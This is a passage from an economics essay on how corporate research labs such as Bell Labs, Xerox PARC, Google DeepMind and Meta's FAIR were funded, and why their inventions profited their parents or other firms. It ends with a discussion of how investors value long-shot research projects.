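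Some research far from commercial use survived at Bell Labs. According to MIT Technology Review, in the late 1990s the lab still employed an astrophysicist who mapped dark matter and a neurobiologist who studied how slugs learn smells. Nearly half of the projects in its physical research laboratory, which had about 140 researchers, had horizons of more than 20 years. But both scientists also did applied work, and the neurobiologist helped build an electronic nose that could distinguish broccoli from lettuce at a supermarket checkout.

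By 2006, Lucent was spending about 1 percent of its revenue on Bell Labs, which also had some government contracts. The National Research Council thought this might be the best practice for a large equipment maker, but because the budget was tied to revenue, it had fallen as Lucent shrank.

### The same retreat at other large firms

Large American companies that had never been part of a telephone monopoly also withdrew from science. In *Killing the Golden Goose?*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015) followed 1,014 publicly traded firms from 1980 to 2007 and matched them to about 312,000 scientific articles written or co-written by their employees. In a broader set of firms that spent money on research and development, the share that published anything in a given year fell from 30 percent to about 10 percent, while the share that obtained patents rose from 20 percent to nearly 30 percent.

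New companies that did little science explain part of that decline, so the researchers also compared each firm with itself over time. The ratio of a firm's publications, weighted by citations, to its accumulated research and development spending fell by about two thirds of its average value between 1980 and 2007. Research and development spending did not fall relative to sales, so firms were moving money from research to development.

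Investors also came to value science less. In 1980, a firm with 10 percent more publications was worth about 0.7 percent more on the stock market, other things being equal. By 2007, the difference was 0.2 percent. The corresponding figure for patents rose from about 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Across 29,752 acquisitions, the extra price buyers paid for a target company's publications also fell, to about zero.

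Arora and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline. It was concentrated in basic science, whereas firms that had merely become more secretive would have cut back most on applied articles, which reveal the most to competitors. Patents cited science as often as before, and cited equally recent work, which suggests that science had not become less useful. American regulation is an unlikely cause because European firms showed the same decline.

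Two explanations fared better. Firms published less when imports from China took a larger share of their industry, and when they narrowed their own range of businesses. The researchers stress that both findings are correlations. The second supports Nelson's argument about firms with many product lines. But the average firm's sales became only about 6.5 percent more concentrated over the whole period, so narrower scope cannot explain most of the decline. Chinese competition cannot explain why the decline began, because the value of science was already falling before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

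They also saw no evidence in 2015 that firms had become worse at keeping the gains from their research. Later work by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer on citations in rivals' patents suggests that firms had become worse at this, but the question is still open.

### Which conditions Bell Labs needed

Bell Labs had a steady income, a large user for its results inside the company, and very little competition. The 1984 breakup took away much of all three at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The 1956 decree is more informative. It took away the chance to profit in other industries but left those three conditions in place, and the laboratory kept growing. A firm can evidently fund general research without selling in many industries if one of its businesses is large enough and uses enough different kinds of science.

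AT&T probably needed that internal user, though not everyone who benefited from the research did. Regulators would have had trouble approving a charge for work with no plausible connection to telephones, and Kelly insisted on such a connection. Other companies later put the transistor into products that AT&T never sold.

Steady income is the closest thing to a requirement for research with no product in sight. After 1984, the successor companies still employed many researchers but expected more of them to help with products within a few years. Businesses other than telephone service can also provide steady income. Riordan points out that General Electric and IBM also did basic research while they had monopolies or near-monopolies in important products, and Google's advertising income may be a modern equivalent.

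Weak competition seems to have mattered mainly because it protected that income. It also did harm, because AT&T could leave good inventions unused, and inventors elsewhere became more active in telecommunications once AT&T's control ended. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to provide steady money without a monopoly, by creating about ten laboratories inside companies. Each company would supply practical problems and about a fifth of a budget of perhaps $120 million a year, and government agencies or charities would pay most of the rest. If such laboratories did well, that would be good evidence that Bell Labs needed the monopoly only for the money.

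## Why Xerox PARC's inventions made money for other firms

Bell Labs had a manufacturer and a telephone network that could use much of what it invented. Xerox, a copier company, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970 and let its researchers work largely on computers, which few Xerox customers had asked for. PARC developed an early personal computer, the Ethernet system for connecting computers within a building, and a screen with windows and a pointer. Other companies made most of the money from all three. *Fumbling the Future*, a 1988 book about PARC, gave its name to the popular view that Xerox wasted its opportunity. But PARC also developed the laser printer, which Xerox sold very successfully.

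### The copier that nobody wanted

Xerox made its fortune from a machine that experts had rejected as too general. Chester Carlson, a patent lawyer, had invented xerography, which uses static electricity to copy an image onto plain paper. The Haloid Company, later renamed Xerox, built the process into a desk-sized copier, the Model 914. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes the copier's difficult start. A typical office copier then sold for $300, and its maker profited mostly from special paper and supplies. The 914 cost about $2,000 to make, and its supplies cost about as much per copy as those of older machines.

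Haloid looked for a larger partner, but Kodak, General Electric and IBM all turned it down. IBM's consultants, Arthur D. Little, found the 914 so versatile that they could hardly name a use it suited especially well. They thought "the very lack of a specific purpose" might be its greatest weakness.

In 1959 Haloid launched the machine alone, leasing it instead of selling it. Customers paid $95 a month, which covered 2,000 copies, and 4 cents for each additional copy. Nine in ten office copiers at the time made fewer than 100 copies a day. At 100 copies a day and 20 working days a month, a customer would have paid only the basic fee, and Haloid would have needed 21 months to recover the cost of making the machine. Customers actually averaged 2,000 copies a day, which brought in about $1,615 a month per machine, enough to cover the manufacturing cost in under six weeks. Haloid's annual revenue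 grew from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972.

### How the copier's success became a filter

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom use the term *business model* for a firm's answers to questions such as who its customers are, what they gain, how they pay, and which parts of the work the firm does itself. An invention's value depends on those answers. The 914 copier, for example, looked nearly worthless as a product to sell but proved very valuable when it was leased.

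Managers cannot examine every possible market for every invention, so they need a rule for deciding which inventions to pursue. The obvious rule is to ask whether an invention would do well under the business model that has made them rich. If it wouldn't, they tend to conclude that the invention is poor, when it may only need a different model. They see less reason to look for another model when the old one has been very successful.

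Xerox's managers first made this mistake with copiers. Because the company earned money on each copy, they wanted ever faster machines, and a later chief executive recalled that a slow copier meant "money plucked out of our pocket". They neglected small, cheap copiers. After an antitrust settlement forced Xerox to license its patents, Japanese manufacturers entered the market with those machines.

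In an earlier paper (in Branscomb, Morse et al., 2000, *Managing Technical Risk*), Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that the same habit sometimes leads companies to overinvest in technologies that suit a familiar model. They give DuPont's work on polymers as an example of the risk.

Another possible explanation for Xerox's caution about computers is the money it had already lost on them. In 1969 the company paid about a billion dollars for a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems, and in 1975 it shut the business down. After losing that much, managers may have been reluctant to try computers again, whatever they thought about charging by the copy.

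### The printer and the personal computer

PARC and the computer maker were both part of a plan by Peter McColough, who became chief executive in 1968. Growth in copier revenue was starting to flatten, and he wanted Xerox to supply what he called "the architecture of information". In *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) give a more defensive motive, IBM's entry into the copier business. In either case, Xerox paid for general research partly because it expected its narrow product to earn less.

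PARC's researchers had generous budgets and few restrictions. By 1973 they had a prototype of the Alto, a personal computer, and by 1975 they were using Ethernet in their building. They developed a practical version of the mouse that Douglas Engelbart's laboratory had demonstrated in 1968.

Gary Starkweather, an optical engineer at a Xerox laboratory near Rochester, New York, had the idea for the laser printer while improving a machine that sent copies over long distances. He realised that a laser could print pages straight from a computer, but his division had no interest in computers. According to Satell (2015), in *How PARC Saved Xerox*, his boss threatened to fire anyone who worked on the idea. Starkweather moved to PARC in 1971. The researchers there were delighted to have him, because their screens could show any image but they had no good way to print them. He had a working prototype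 within ten months.

In 1977 Xerox brought out a commercial laser printer, the 9700, which was based on an existing copier and printed two pages a second. Banks used it to print millions of statements a month. Like Xerox's copier customers, they wanted a fast, reliable machine for very large numbers of pages, with a technician to repair it. Xerox already had most of the complementary assets it needed, although one former employee, commenting on Satell's article, remembered having to learn to sell to the data center instead of the front office.

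Xerox tried to sell the personal computer much as it sold copiers. The Star, a workstation based on PARC's research, went on sale in 1981 for $16,995. A system for three users, with a network and a shared printer, cost more than $100,000. Xerox's own sales staff offered the Star mainly to very large companies, and buyers could not add other firms' equipment or software. In August 1981 IBM introduced its PC, and many other companies soon made parts and programs for it. A personal computer becomes more useful as other firms make products for it. Copier customers had little to gain from such products, so Xerox had never needed to encourage other firms to make them.

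### Thirty-five companies that left

Some of PARC's researchers thought their inventions could earn more elsewhere. In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough (2003) analysed 35 companies that emerged from Xerox's research centers between 1979 and 1998. Each had to be a new legal entity, use technology that a Xerox center had worked on for at least a year, and employ at least one researcher who had left Xerox with that technology. This definition excludes established companies that used PARC's ideas, such as Apple, which made the graphical interface popular with its Macintosh.

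At first, Xerox gave departing employees easy terms. Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, founded 3Com in 1979 and paid $1,000 for a licence to four Xerox patents. Xerox deliberately kept the price low. It used many Digital Equipment Corporation computers and wanted a standard for connecting them to its own printers and workstations, and Metcalfe was helping to arrange one. Managers valued Ethernet for what it could do for Xerox's products and apparently placed no value on other uses.

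Charles Geschke and John Warnock wanted to turn PARC's language for describing printed pages into an open standard. Robert Adams, who ran the printing division, could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. After more than a year of argument, Geschke and Warnock left to found Adobe.

Stung by *Fumbling the Future*, Xerox's chairman later took a more systematic approach and set aside $30 million for a venture fund, Xerox Technology Ventures, with Adams as president. The fund's three partners could spend up to $2 million at a time without asking permission, and they received a fifth of the profits. They usually hired chief executives from outside, gave employees options on real shares, and planned to let Xerox's stake in each company fall below half.

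Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe six of the 35 companies in detail.

| Company | Original approach | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Make networking equipment and sell it through its own staff | Sold Ethernet cards for IBM PCs through independent dealers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Adobe | Sell complete publishing systems | Licensed only its software, to makers of computers and printers | Worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
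| SynOptics | Install fiber-optic networks | Ran fast networks on copper wire that IBM's customers already had | Created substantial value |
| Documentum | Build on PARC software that needed special hardware | Rewrote the software for customers' existing computers | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading, in 1996 |
| Metaphor | Sell database systems with its own hardware and sales staff | Very little | IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
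| LiveWorks | Sell electronic whiteboards through Xerox's sales staff | Very little until near the end | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

The four successful companies either stopped trying to supply whole systems or had never tried. Each sold one part that worked with other companies' products, so it could reach far more customers than Xerox did with closed systems. Adobe changed course on other people's advice. Gordon Bell, the leading engineer at Digital, told Adobe's founders not to build the whole system, and Steve Jobs of Apple offered to buy just the software, though they refused him at first.

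David Liddle, a founder of Metaphor, denied that his business model was the problem. He said that when the company started in 1982, there were no standards to build on and no packaged software, so it had to make everything itself. Adobe started at about the same time and faced similar conditions, but it had Jobs as a customer, and Metaphor may not have had a customer like him.

Six companies are too few to settle the question, especially since Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose them to illustrate different approaches. They warn against the circular reasoning of calling a business model good because the company succeeded, and note that some of the other spin-offs changed their models and still failed.

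The full set of 35 companies offers somewhat better evidence. Chesbrough found that companies with more venture capitalists on their boards did better financially, and that those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. His interviews suggest that the companies Xerox managed looked for markets close to Xerox's own, while outside investors encouraged a wider search. But the venture capitalists may simply have chosen to join the more promising companies.

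Gompers and Lerner report results that seem to conflict with this finding. The Xerox fund's successes were mostly in document processing, close to Xerox's main business. In a sample of more than 30,000 venture investments from 1983 to 1994, corporate investments were at least as successful as those of independent funds, especially when the new company's business was related to the parent's. Documentum may reconcile the two findings. It served Xerox's customers and at first relied heavily on Xerox's sales staff, but its software ran on computers that Xerox did not make. Staying close to the parent's customers seems to have harmed new companies less than copying the parent's habits did.

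### Did Xerox fail?

In June 2000 investors valued Xerox at about $13 billion, less than either 3Com or Adobe. This comparison overstates what Xerox lost. The dot-com boom had only just peaked, and 3Com's value included most of Palm, a maker of handheld organisers that had nothing to do with Ethernet. Both companies had also spent two decades and a lot of outside money developing products that Xerox would probably never have made. Xerox's loss was closer to the value of the shares it could have asked for when the researchers left. If it had still owned 10 percent of each company, its stakes would have been worth about $3.2 billion, a quarter of its own market value.

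Xerox itself made money from the laser printer, another PARC invention. ETHW (2012), an engineering history site, repeats the writer Malcolm Gladwell's estimate that the printer "made billions" and paid for everything else at PARC many times over. Satell also calls it a multi-billion-dollar product. Neither gives accounts for the printer or a budget for PARC, and "billions" could mean sales rather than profit. Suppose that Xerox sold $2 billion worth of laser printers and kept a tenth as profit. The resulting $200 million would pay for ten years of a laboratory that cost $20 million a year, but only once. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe the printing business as large and profitable, though they cite a magazine article co-written by a PARC scientist.

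PARC's share of the credit for the profit is also hard to determine. Starkweather had the idea before he arrived, and the 9700 depended on Xerox's copier engineering and copier sales force. But his previous division had tried to stop him, while PARC's computer researchers supported him and gave him a use for the printer. Gladwell concludes that Xerox invented the laser printer because it had invented the personal computer. PARC very probably earned Xerox more than it cost, but nobody has shown how much more.

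A company can therefore rationally fund general research and sell only the results that suit its present customers. Suppose a laboratory costs $200 million and produces ten inventions, each worth $100 million to a firm equipped to sell it. If the parent company can sell only three, it still makes $100 million after paying for the laboratory. It could not have saved money by funding just those three, because nobody knew beforehand which they would be. *The Era of Open Innovation* summarises Chesbrough's interpretation that Xerox's managers deliberately moved the other technologies out of the company rather than losing them through mismanagement.

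Xerox could still have charged more for the inventions that left the company. Its venture fund shows that it was able to do so, at least for a while. After about four years, according to Tech Monitor, the fund had set up 14 companies, of which 11 survived, and had roughly earned back its $30 million on paper. By 1996 its gains had reached about $219 million, by Gompers and Lerner's conservative estimate. Xerox's return after fees was at least 56 percent a year, while independent funds that started in 1989 averaged 13.7 percent.

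Xerox nevertheless closed the fund in 1996, before its planned ten years were up, and replaced it with a unit that kept tighter control of new companies. One reason may be that the gains were small for a company of Xerox's size. Xerox's share was at least $175 million over eight years, or about $22 million a year. According to strategy+business, the company was spending $1.6 billion a year on research and development, mostly on printers and copiers. Even an outstanding venture fund earned little more than 1 percent of that amount, so a modest improvement to the copier business could easily have been worth more.

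Licensing has not been an easy alternative. When PARC became a separate subsidiary in 2002, it planned to fund itself with royalties from its many patents. Management Innovation eXchange reports that the plan failed, mainly because the market for patent licences was unpredictable. Chesbrough argues that companies should trade ideas with outsiders much more freely, which he calls open innovation. Trott, in *Open Innovation*, objects that this sets up a false choice between open and closed research. Xerox did both, since it kept the Star closed while sharing Ethernet with Digital and Intel and buying shares in Apple.

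### The laboratories nobody remembers

PARC is famous because its inventions changed computing, which makes it a poor guide to what a company should expect from a laboratory. Suppose 100 companies each spend $100 million on research, and two of them earn $2 billion each while the rest earn nothing. Together they have spent $10 billion to earn $4 billion. Anyone who studies only the two successes will find a twentyfold return and may conclude that other companies are too cautious about funding research.

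The record of the spin-offs has a similar bias. An invention that Xerox rejected appears among the 35 only if somebody believed in it enough to start a company. If nobody else wanted the idea either, Xerox's managers were probably right to reject it, but the record omits that decision. It therefore makes the managers' judgment look worse than it was. The studies of corporate science described earlier avoid much of this problem because they cover hundreds of firms whose laboratories never became famous.

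## How Google and Meta paid for AI research from advertising

Google gets most of its revenue from advertising, and for more than a decade it has used part of the profit to pay for AI research. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI, a far smaller company, made it famous by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Xerox had a similar experience with the personal computer, but Google could put much of its researchers' work into products that hundreds of millions of people already used.

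### What the research cost and what it earned

Google Brain, the company's first large neural network group, grew out of X, its laboratory for long-range projects. The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) credits Brain with making speech recognition on Android phones almost as good as human transcription, and with similar gains in image recognition. Uberbin's *Astro Teller y el ROI de Google X* quotes the head of X as saying that Brain alone produced value for Google comparable to everything X had cost, though he had an incentive to estimate that value generously and gave no figures.

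Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (2017) that its researchers set their own agendas and had published hundreds of papers, while also doing separate research for products.

Google bought its other laboratory, DeepMind in London, for £400 million in 2014, according to BNN Bloomberg. DeepMind was best known for specialised systems such as AlphaGo. As a British company, it had to file accounts, which show unusually clearly what general research costs a large firm.

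| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 265 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | +44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | +102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | +61 |

DeepMind's move into profit is weak evidence of how useful its research was. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021) points out that DeepMind's only customers were Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Alphabet's subsidiaries. Revenue tripled in 2020, while expenses rose only from £717 million to £780 million. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) states that the company's fee was its expenses plus a margin. The margin was about 7 percent in 2022, so spending another £100 million would have added about £7 million to its profit. The research can hardly have become three times as useful in a year, so the 2020 jump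 in revenue probably came from a change in how Alphabet paid.

Before that, Google covered DeepMind's losses. Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, reports that in 2019 Google waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

DeepMind's expenses, which are more informative than its profits, were £1.01 billion in 2022. That is roughly $1.2 billion, or about 40 cents for every $100 of Alphabet's 2023 revenue, compared with the 10 to 25 cents the Bell System spent on research by the earlier estimate. DeepMind's figure may be too low, because it owned only £422,000 worth of equipment and must have trained its models on other people's computers. The figure also does not include Brain's costs. Even so, Google was profitable enough to pay for both laboratories without needing either to sell anything.

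### Why Google gave the transformer away

Earlier language networks processed a passage one word at a time and tended to lose information from its beginning. A transformer compares every word directly with every other word, and chips that do many calculations at once can make these comparisons simultaneously. Eight Google researchers tested the design on translation, and it beat all previous systems after three and a half days of training. Google applied for patents, mainly to defend itself against other companies' patents, and let the researchers publish.

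Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), written by a former Brain researcher, explains why a company would give away such expensive work. Publishing helped Google hire, since machine learning experts want to work with the best-known researchers. Secrecy would have protected less than it seems, because researchers can resign and take what they know with them. Publishing also drew other people into fields Google cared about, such as language, and Google was one of the few companies that could bring their improvements to a billion users.

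The last argument depends on who else can use the results. If an idea would earn Google $1 billion as a secret and $3 billion after outsiders have improved it, Google should publish, even if the outsiders gain $10 billion. But if one of the outsiders can use the idea to take $4 billion of Google's search profit, publishing leaves Google $1 billion worse off than if it had never had the idea. Google could reasonably ignore this danger in 2017, but not after OpenAI allied itself with Microsoft, which could also reach a billion people.

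### Why Google did not sell a chatbot first

Google had the technology. It used transformers in its translation service in 2018 and in search a year later. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's eight inventors, later said that Google could have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. By 2022 it had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public.

Managers at the time attributed Google's caution to the risk to its reputation. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes a CNBC account of a December 2022 staff meeting, at which Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would hurt it more. Two months later, a chatbot mistake helped erase $100 billion from Alphabet's market value, according to The Japan Times (2023). That seems to prove Dean right, though investors may have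 been reacting more to Google falling behind than to the mistake.

Chatbots were also expensive to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, thought that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Scientific American's *What Do Google’s AI Answers Cost the Environment?* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that answering half of all searches with 50 words of AI text could cost Google $6 billion a year. This would have been about 2 percent of Alphabet's 2023 revenue, a significant but affordable expense. Although cost is a good reason to keep a model out of a free search engine, it is a poor reason not to sell subscriptions to a separate chatbot.

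Many people suspect that Google held back to protect its search advertising. A page of links has room for several advertisements, and a user who gets a single good answer has less reason to click on any of them. Arrow's monopolist would have held back for the same reason until a rival appeared. This suspicion is hard to test because a firm worried about its reputation would also have waited for another firm to go first.

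Search revenue has held up better than such fears suggest. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that search revenue grew 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Growth slowed to 17 and then 12 percent in the next two quarters, so the damage may only have been delayed.

Google also doubted that a chatbot was worth much. Around 2017 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, proposed replacing Google's whole search index with one huge transformer, and even another co-inventor thought the idea ridiculous. Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* that the company had underinvested and had not taken the technology as seriously as it should have. He also admitted that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, according to Search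 Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

Google's size made doubts harder to overcome. Advisor Perspectives (2023) estimates that Google had 7,133 people working on AI, compared with about 150 researchers at OpenAI, and reports that Google's researchers needed approval from several layers of managers for an idea.

Google probably held back mainly because it doubted the technology's value and feared for its reputation. If it had feared only for its reputation or its advertising, it could still have trained much larger models in private, to be ready to respond to a rival. It did not spend the money to do so, which suggests its managers did not expect much from larger models. Fear for its reputation better explains why it did not release the chatbot it already had.

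### What changed after ChatGPT

In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind. Newsio (2023) reports that the two pooled their computing resources. If each had trained its own frontier model, Google would have paid twice for training, the largest expense in AI. Alphabet also changed how it reported the costs of the Google Research teams that moved to the new laboratory. It had counted them under the division that contains search, and it began counting them as corporate costs. The change suits research that every division uses, and it makes the advertising business look more profitable.

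Google also became more secretive. According to press reports, Dean told researchers in early 2023 to hold papers back until Google had turned the work into products, and by 2025 Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Modern Descartes had expected this, and had also expected managers to push researchers towards language models, "first with the carrot, and then the stick."

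Google had waited for another company to release a chatbot first, but it then began releasing models much more often. It introduced the first of its Gemini models in December 2023 and has since replaced its models every few months, with several new versions in autumn 2026.

Google still has trouble keeping its AI researchers. All eight inventors of the transformer left. One of them, Noam Shazeer, returned in a licensing deal thought to have earned him hundreds of millions of dollars. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he was leaving again, and that John Jumper, who had led the work on AlphaFold, was leaving for Anthropic. Google had been giving researchers stock options that vest unusually fast, but it gets nothing in return if they leave anyway.

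### One model for search, phones, cloud and office software

A general model suits Google because the company already has many products that can use it, including a search engine, the Android phone system, the Workspace office programs and a cloud business that rents computing to other firms. In the break-even rule, Google starts with many uses (N), and it keeps much of the gain because it owns the products. A start-up with an equally good model would have to find customers for each use.

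Small improvements are also worth a great deal at this scale. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts revenue from search and related services at $63.35 billion for the third quarter. A model that raised that revenue by 1 percent would bring in about $2.5 billion a year, twice what DeepMind spent in 2022. But better answers do not necessarily increase advertising revenue. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI had helped the number of searches grow at its fastest rate in five years, yet search revenue grew more slowly that quarter than in the previous two.

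The cloud business lets Google sell its general technology to companies that would never advertise with it. Quarterly cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that counts of spending on AI models understate Google's position because Google includes much of its AI in cloud and office contracts. That is fair, but this bundling also makes it hard to know how much customers would pay for Gemini by itself.

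Google's own chips, called tensor processing units, lower the cost of each additional use because Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Google can use the same machines to train Gemini, answer searches and serve cloud customers. Many products also run similar calculations because they share a single family of models, and that volume makes a specialised chip worthwhile. Modern Descartes thinks Google wasted its early lead when Nvidia's chips and the programming library PyTorch overtook Google's own chips and library. Google's chips can still save it money even if most outside programmers prefer Nvidia's.

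Advertising no longer pays for all of this. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, and expects to spend $300 billion in 2027. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative $9.1 billion, even after it had raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, also reports that Alphabet has made $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031. That equals about two years of revenue at Alphabet's current rate.

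### Meta's free models and its change of plan

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun. FAIR published its research freely and gave away software, including PyTorch. From 2023 Meta also let outsiders download the weights of its Llama models. It could afford this because it sold advertising and did not depend on selling access to models. Outside programmers might improve Llama at no cost to Meta, and companies that used Llama had less reason to pay Meta's rivals for their models.

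Meta had fewer ways than Google to earn money from a general model. It could use one to choose posts, target advertisements and run assistants in its own apps, but it had no large cloud business to sell one through. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered researchers very high pay. LeCun left later that year.

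By August 2026 Meta was carrying out a plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). The co-founder Meta hired was Luke Metz, who came from OpenAI, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). Two weeks later Meta lost a leading researcher, Andrew Tulloch, who had put off leaving until it launched its Muse assistant and a new family of open models, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

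Advertising revenue has paid for better models. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and *Meta Muse Wonder ile yapay zekâ yarışında iddialı* (Küstür, 2026) describes two more, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, in October. Meta also still gives away some of its work.

Meta has had more trouble with products. In *Meta's Complicated AI Context*, Siegler (2026) found Meta back near the frontier in August but doubted that it could build something people wanted to use, because it had recently struggled whenever it could not buy a product. In December Pejic still thought its models had little influence in the market. It is too early to judge the newest models, but Meta's problem looks more like Xerox's than like a shortage of research.

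### Where the older laboratories are a poor guide

Google and Meta share some of the conditions that supported Bell Labs.

| Condition | Bell Labs before 1984 | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | Telephone bills | Mostly advertising, now with share sales | Advertising |
| Users inside the company | The telephone network | Search, phones, office software and cloud | Social apps and advertising |
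| Ways to sell to other industries | Very few after 1956 | A large cloud business | Few |
| Rivals | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Xerox judged inventions by what they could do for its copier business, and Google at first judged language models by whether they could answer search queries cheaply, reliably and in a fraction of a second. But Google handled one outside opportunity better than Xerox handled most of its spin-offs. By early 2023 it had invested $400 million in Anthropic, so it stood to gain if that rival made better use of the transformer than Google did.

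Google and Meta have less secure income than AT&T had. AT&T had little to gain by cutting research, but Google and Meta could keep the money they saved, so their research depends much more on how valuable their managers think it is.

Above all, Google and Meta face much stronger rivals than AT&T did. AT&T kept an answering machine secret for years, and no competitor could exploit the delay. Google published the transformer five years before ChatGPT launched, but then had to reorganise its laboratories within months. Competition has made Google use its research faster, but also made that research far more expensive. Alphabet's spending on buildings and equipment came to 40 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that equipment serves cloud customers, but a laboratory that needs so much of it can no longer rely on its costs going unnoticed in the parent company's accounts,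 as Bell Labs could with its few hundred physicists and mathematicians.

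## What investors pay for and when they stop waiting

Google could pay for general research out of its advertising income, so its managers didn't need to persuade outside investors to fund it. A laboratory without a rich parent company does, and those investors could put their money into something safer. They have still given billions of dollars to AI companies that had nothing to sell, and such bets are less reckless than they look once you do the arithmetic.

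### Why a long shot can beat a sure thing

Suppose an investor can put $10 million into either a maker of narrow software or a laboratory that hopes to build a general system. The software maker is certain to return $20 million. The laboratory has a 5 percent chance of returning $1 billion and will otherwise return nothing. Its average return is $50 million, so it is the better bet for an investor who can afford to lose the $10 million.

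Venture capital funds, which invest other people's money in young companies, can afford to lose some bets because they make many. A fund that makes 20 independent bets like this one has a 64 percent chance of at least one success, and a single success returns five times the whole fund. But bets on AI laboratories are not independent. If general models stopped improving, most of the laboratories would fail together, so a fund that owned 20 of them would be little safer than one that owned a single laboratory.

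Returns on start-ups are lopsided. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that about 55 percent of the start-ups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while 6 percent returned more than five times the money invested.

Shareholders and lenders can both lose everything they put in, but no more, and lenders earn only interest if the company succeeds, while shareholders share in its full gains. If a laboratory had a 5 percent chance of repaying a loan, the lender would have to demand twenty times the amount lent to break even, which is why young laboratories sell shares instead of borrowing. Even a failed laboratory may be worth something to a company that wants its staff. In 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million to license the models of Inflection, a struggling start-up, and hired most of its employees. Inflection's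 investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in.

The case for the long shot depends heavily on its probability of success, which nobody can measure. If that probability is 2 percent instead of 5, the 100-fold bet has only the same expected return as the sure doubling, and an investor can't determine which figure is right by inspecting a laboratory. Early investors also have to share the gain with later ones. If later investors end up with half of the company, its value must grow 200-fold for the first investor to make a 100-fold return.

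Funding a project in stages can make it profitable on average when funding it all at once would lose money. Suppose a general system would earn $1 billion, costs $100 million, and has a 5 percent chance of working. An investor who pays for everything at the start loses $50 million on average. Now suppose a $10 million experiment shows four times in five that the approach is hopeless, and the remaining projects cost another $90 million and work one time in four. The overall chance of success is still 5 percent, but the expected cost falls to $28 million because the investor usually stops after the experiment. The investor now gains $22 million on average. In the break-even rule, staging lowers F, the development cost.

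Funding in stages helps only if early results help predict later ones. Language models are unusually suited to it because the performance of small models predicts that of larger ones fairly well, so a laboratory can show investors a rising curve before asking for more money. A mathematician who may need ten years to understand a problem has no such curve to show. Staged funding therefore favours general systems that improve visibly at every step over the basic research that might lead to the next kind of system.

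### What waiting adds to the break-even rule

So far the break-even rule has treated a dollar saved in five years as equal to a dollar spent today. An investor who could earn 15 percent a year elsewhere would not agree, since a dollar invested at that rate grows to about $2.01 in five years. If the gains arrive t years after the firm pays for the general system, and its investors require a yearly return of R, the general system is worthwhile when

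**N > F × (1 + R)^t / (p × s × (c − a))**

If a hypothetical $200 million system has a one in four chance of working, a firm that keeps half of the savings needs 200 uses to break even. That number rises to about 402 if the gains are five years away and investors require a 15 percent annual return. The table shows the threshold for the same system with other delays and required returns.

| Years until the gains arrive | 5 percent required | 15 percent required | 30 percent required |
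|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 221 | 265 | 338 |
| 5 | 255 | 402 | 743 |
| 10 | 326 | 809 | 2,757 |

A ten-year project is quite feasible for a firm if its backers want a 5 percent annual return, but nearly impossible if they want 30 percent. This is one reason Bell Labs, which had a regulated income, could study semiconductor surfaces while most companies could not.

The required return should not include the chance that the project fails, because p already covers it. Managers who put p at one in four, and then raise the required return from 15 to 30 percent because the project is uncertain, count the same risk twice and would demand 743 uses when 402 are enough.

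A high threshold doesn't necessarily mean investors are impatient. If they can earn 15 percent on something equally risky, a firm with only 300 uses should turn the project down, because doing so will leave its owners richer. Economists use *short-termism* only for cases where managers turn down projects that their own investors would want if they knew all the facts.

### How rational investors can make managers hurry

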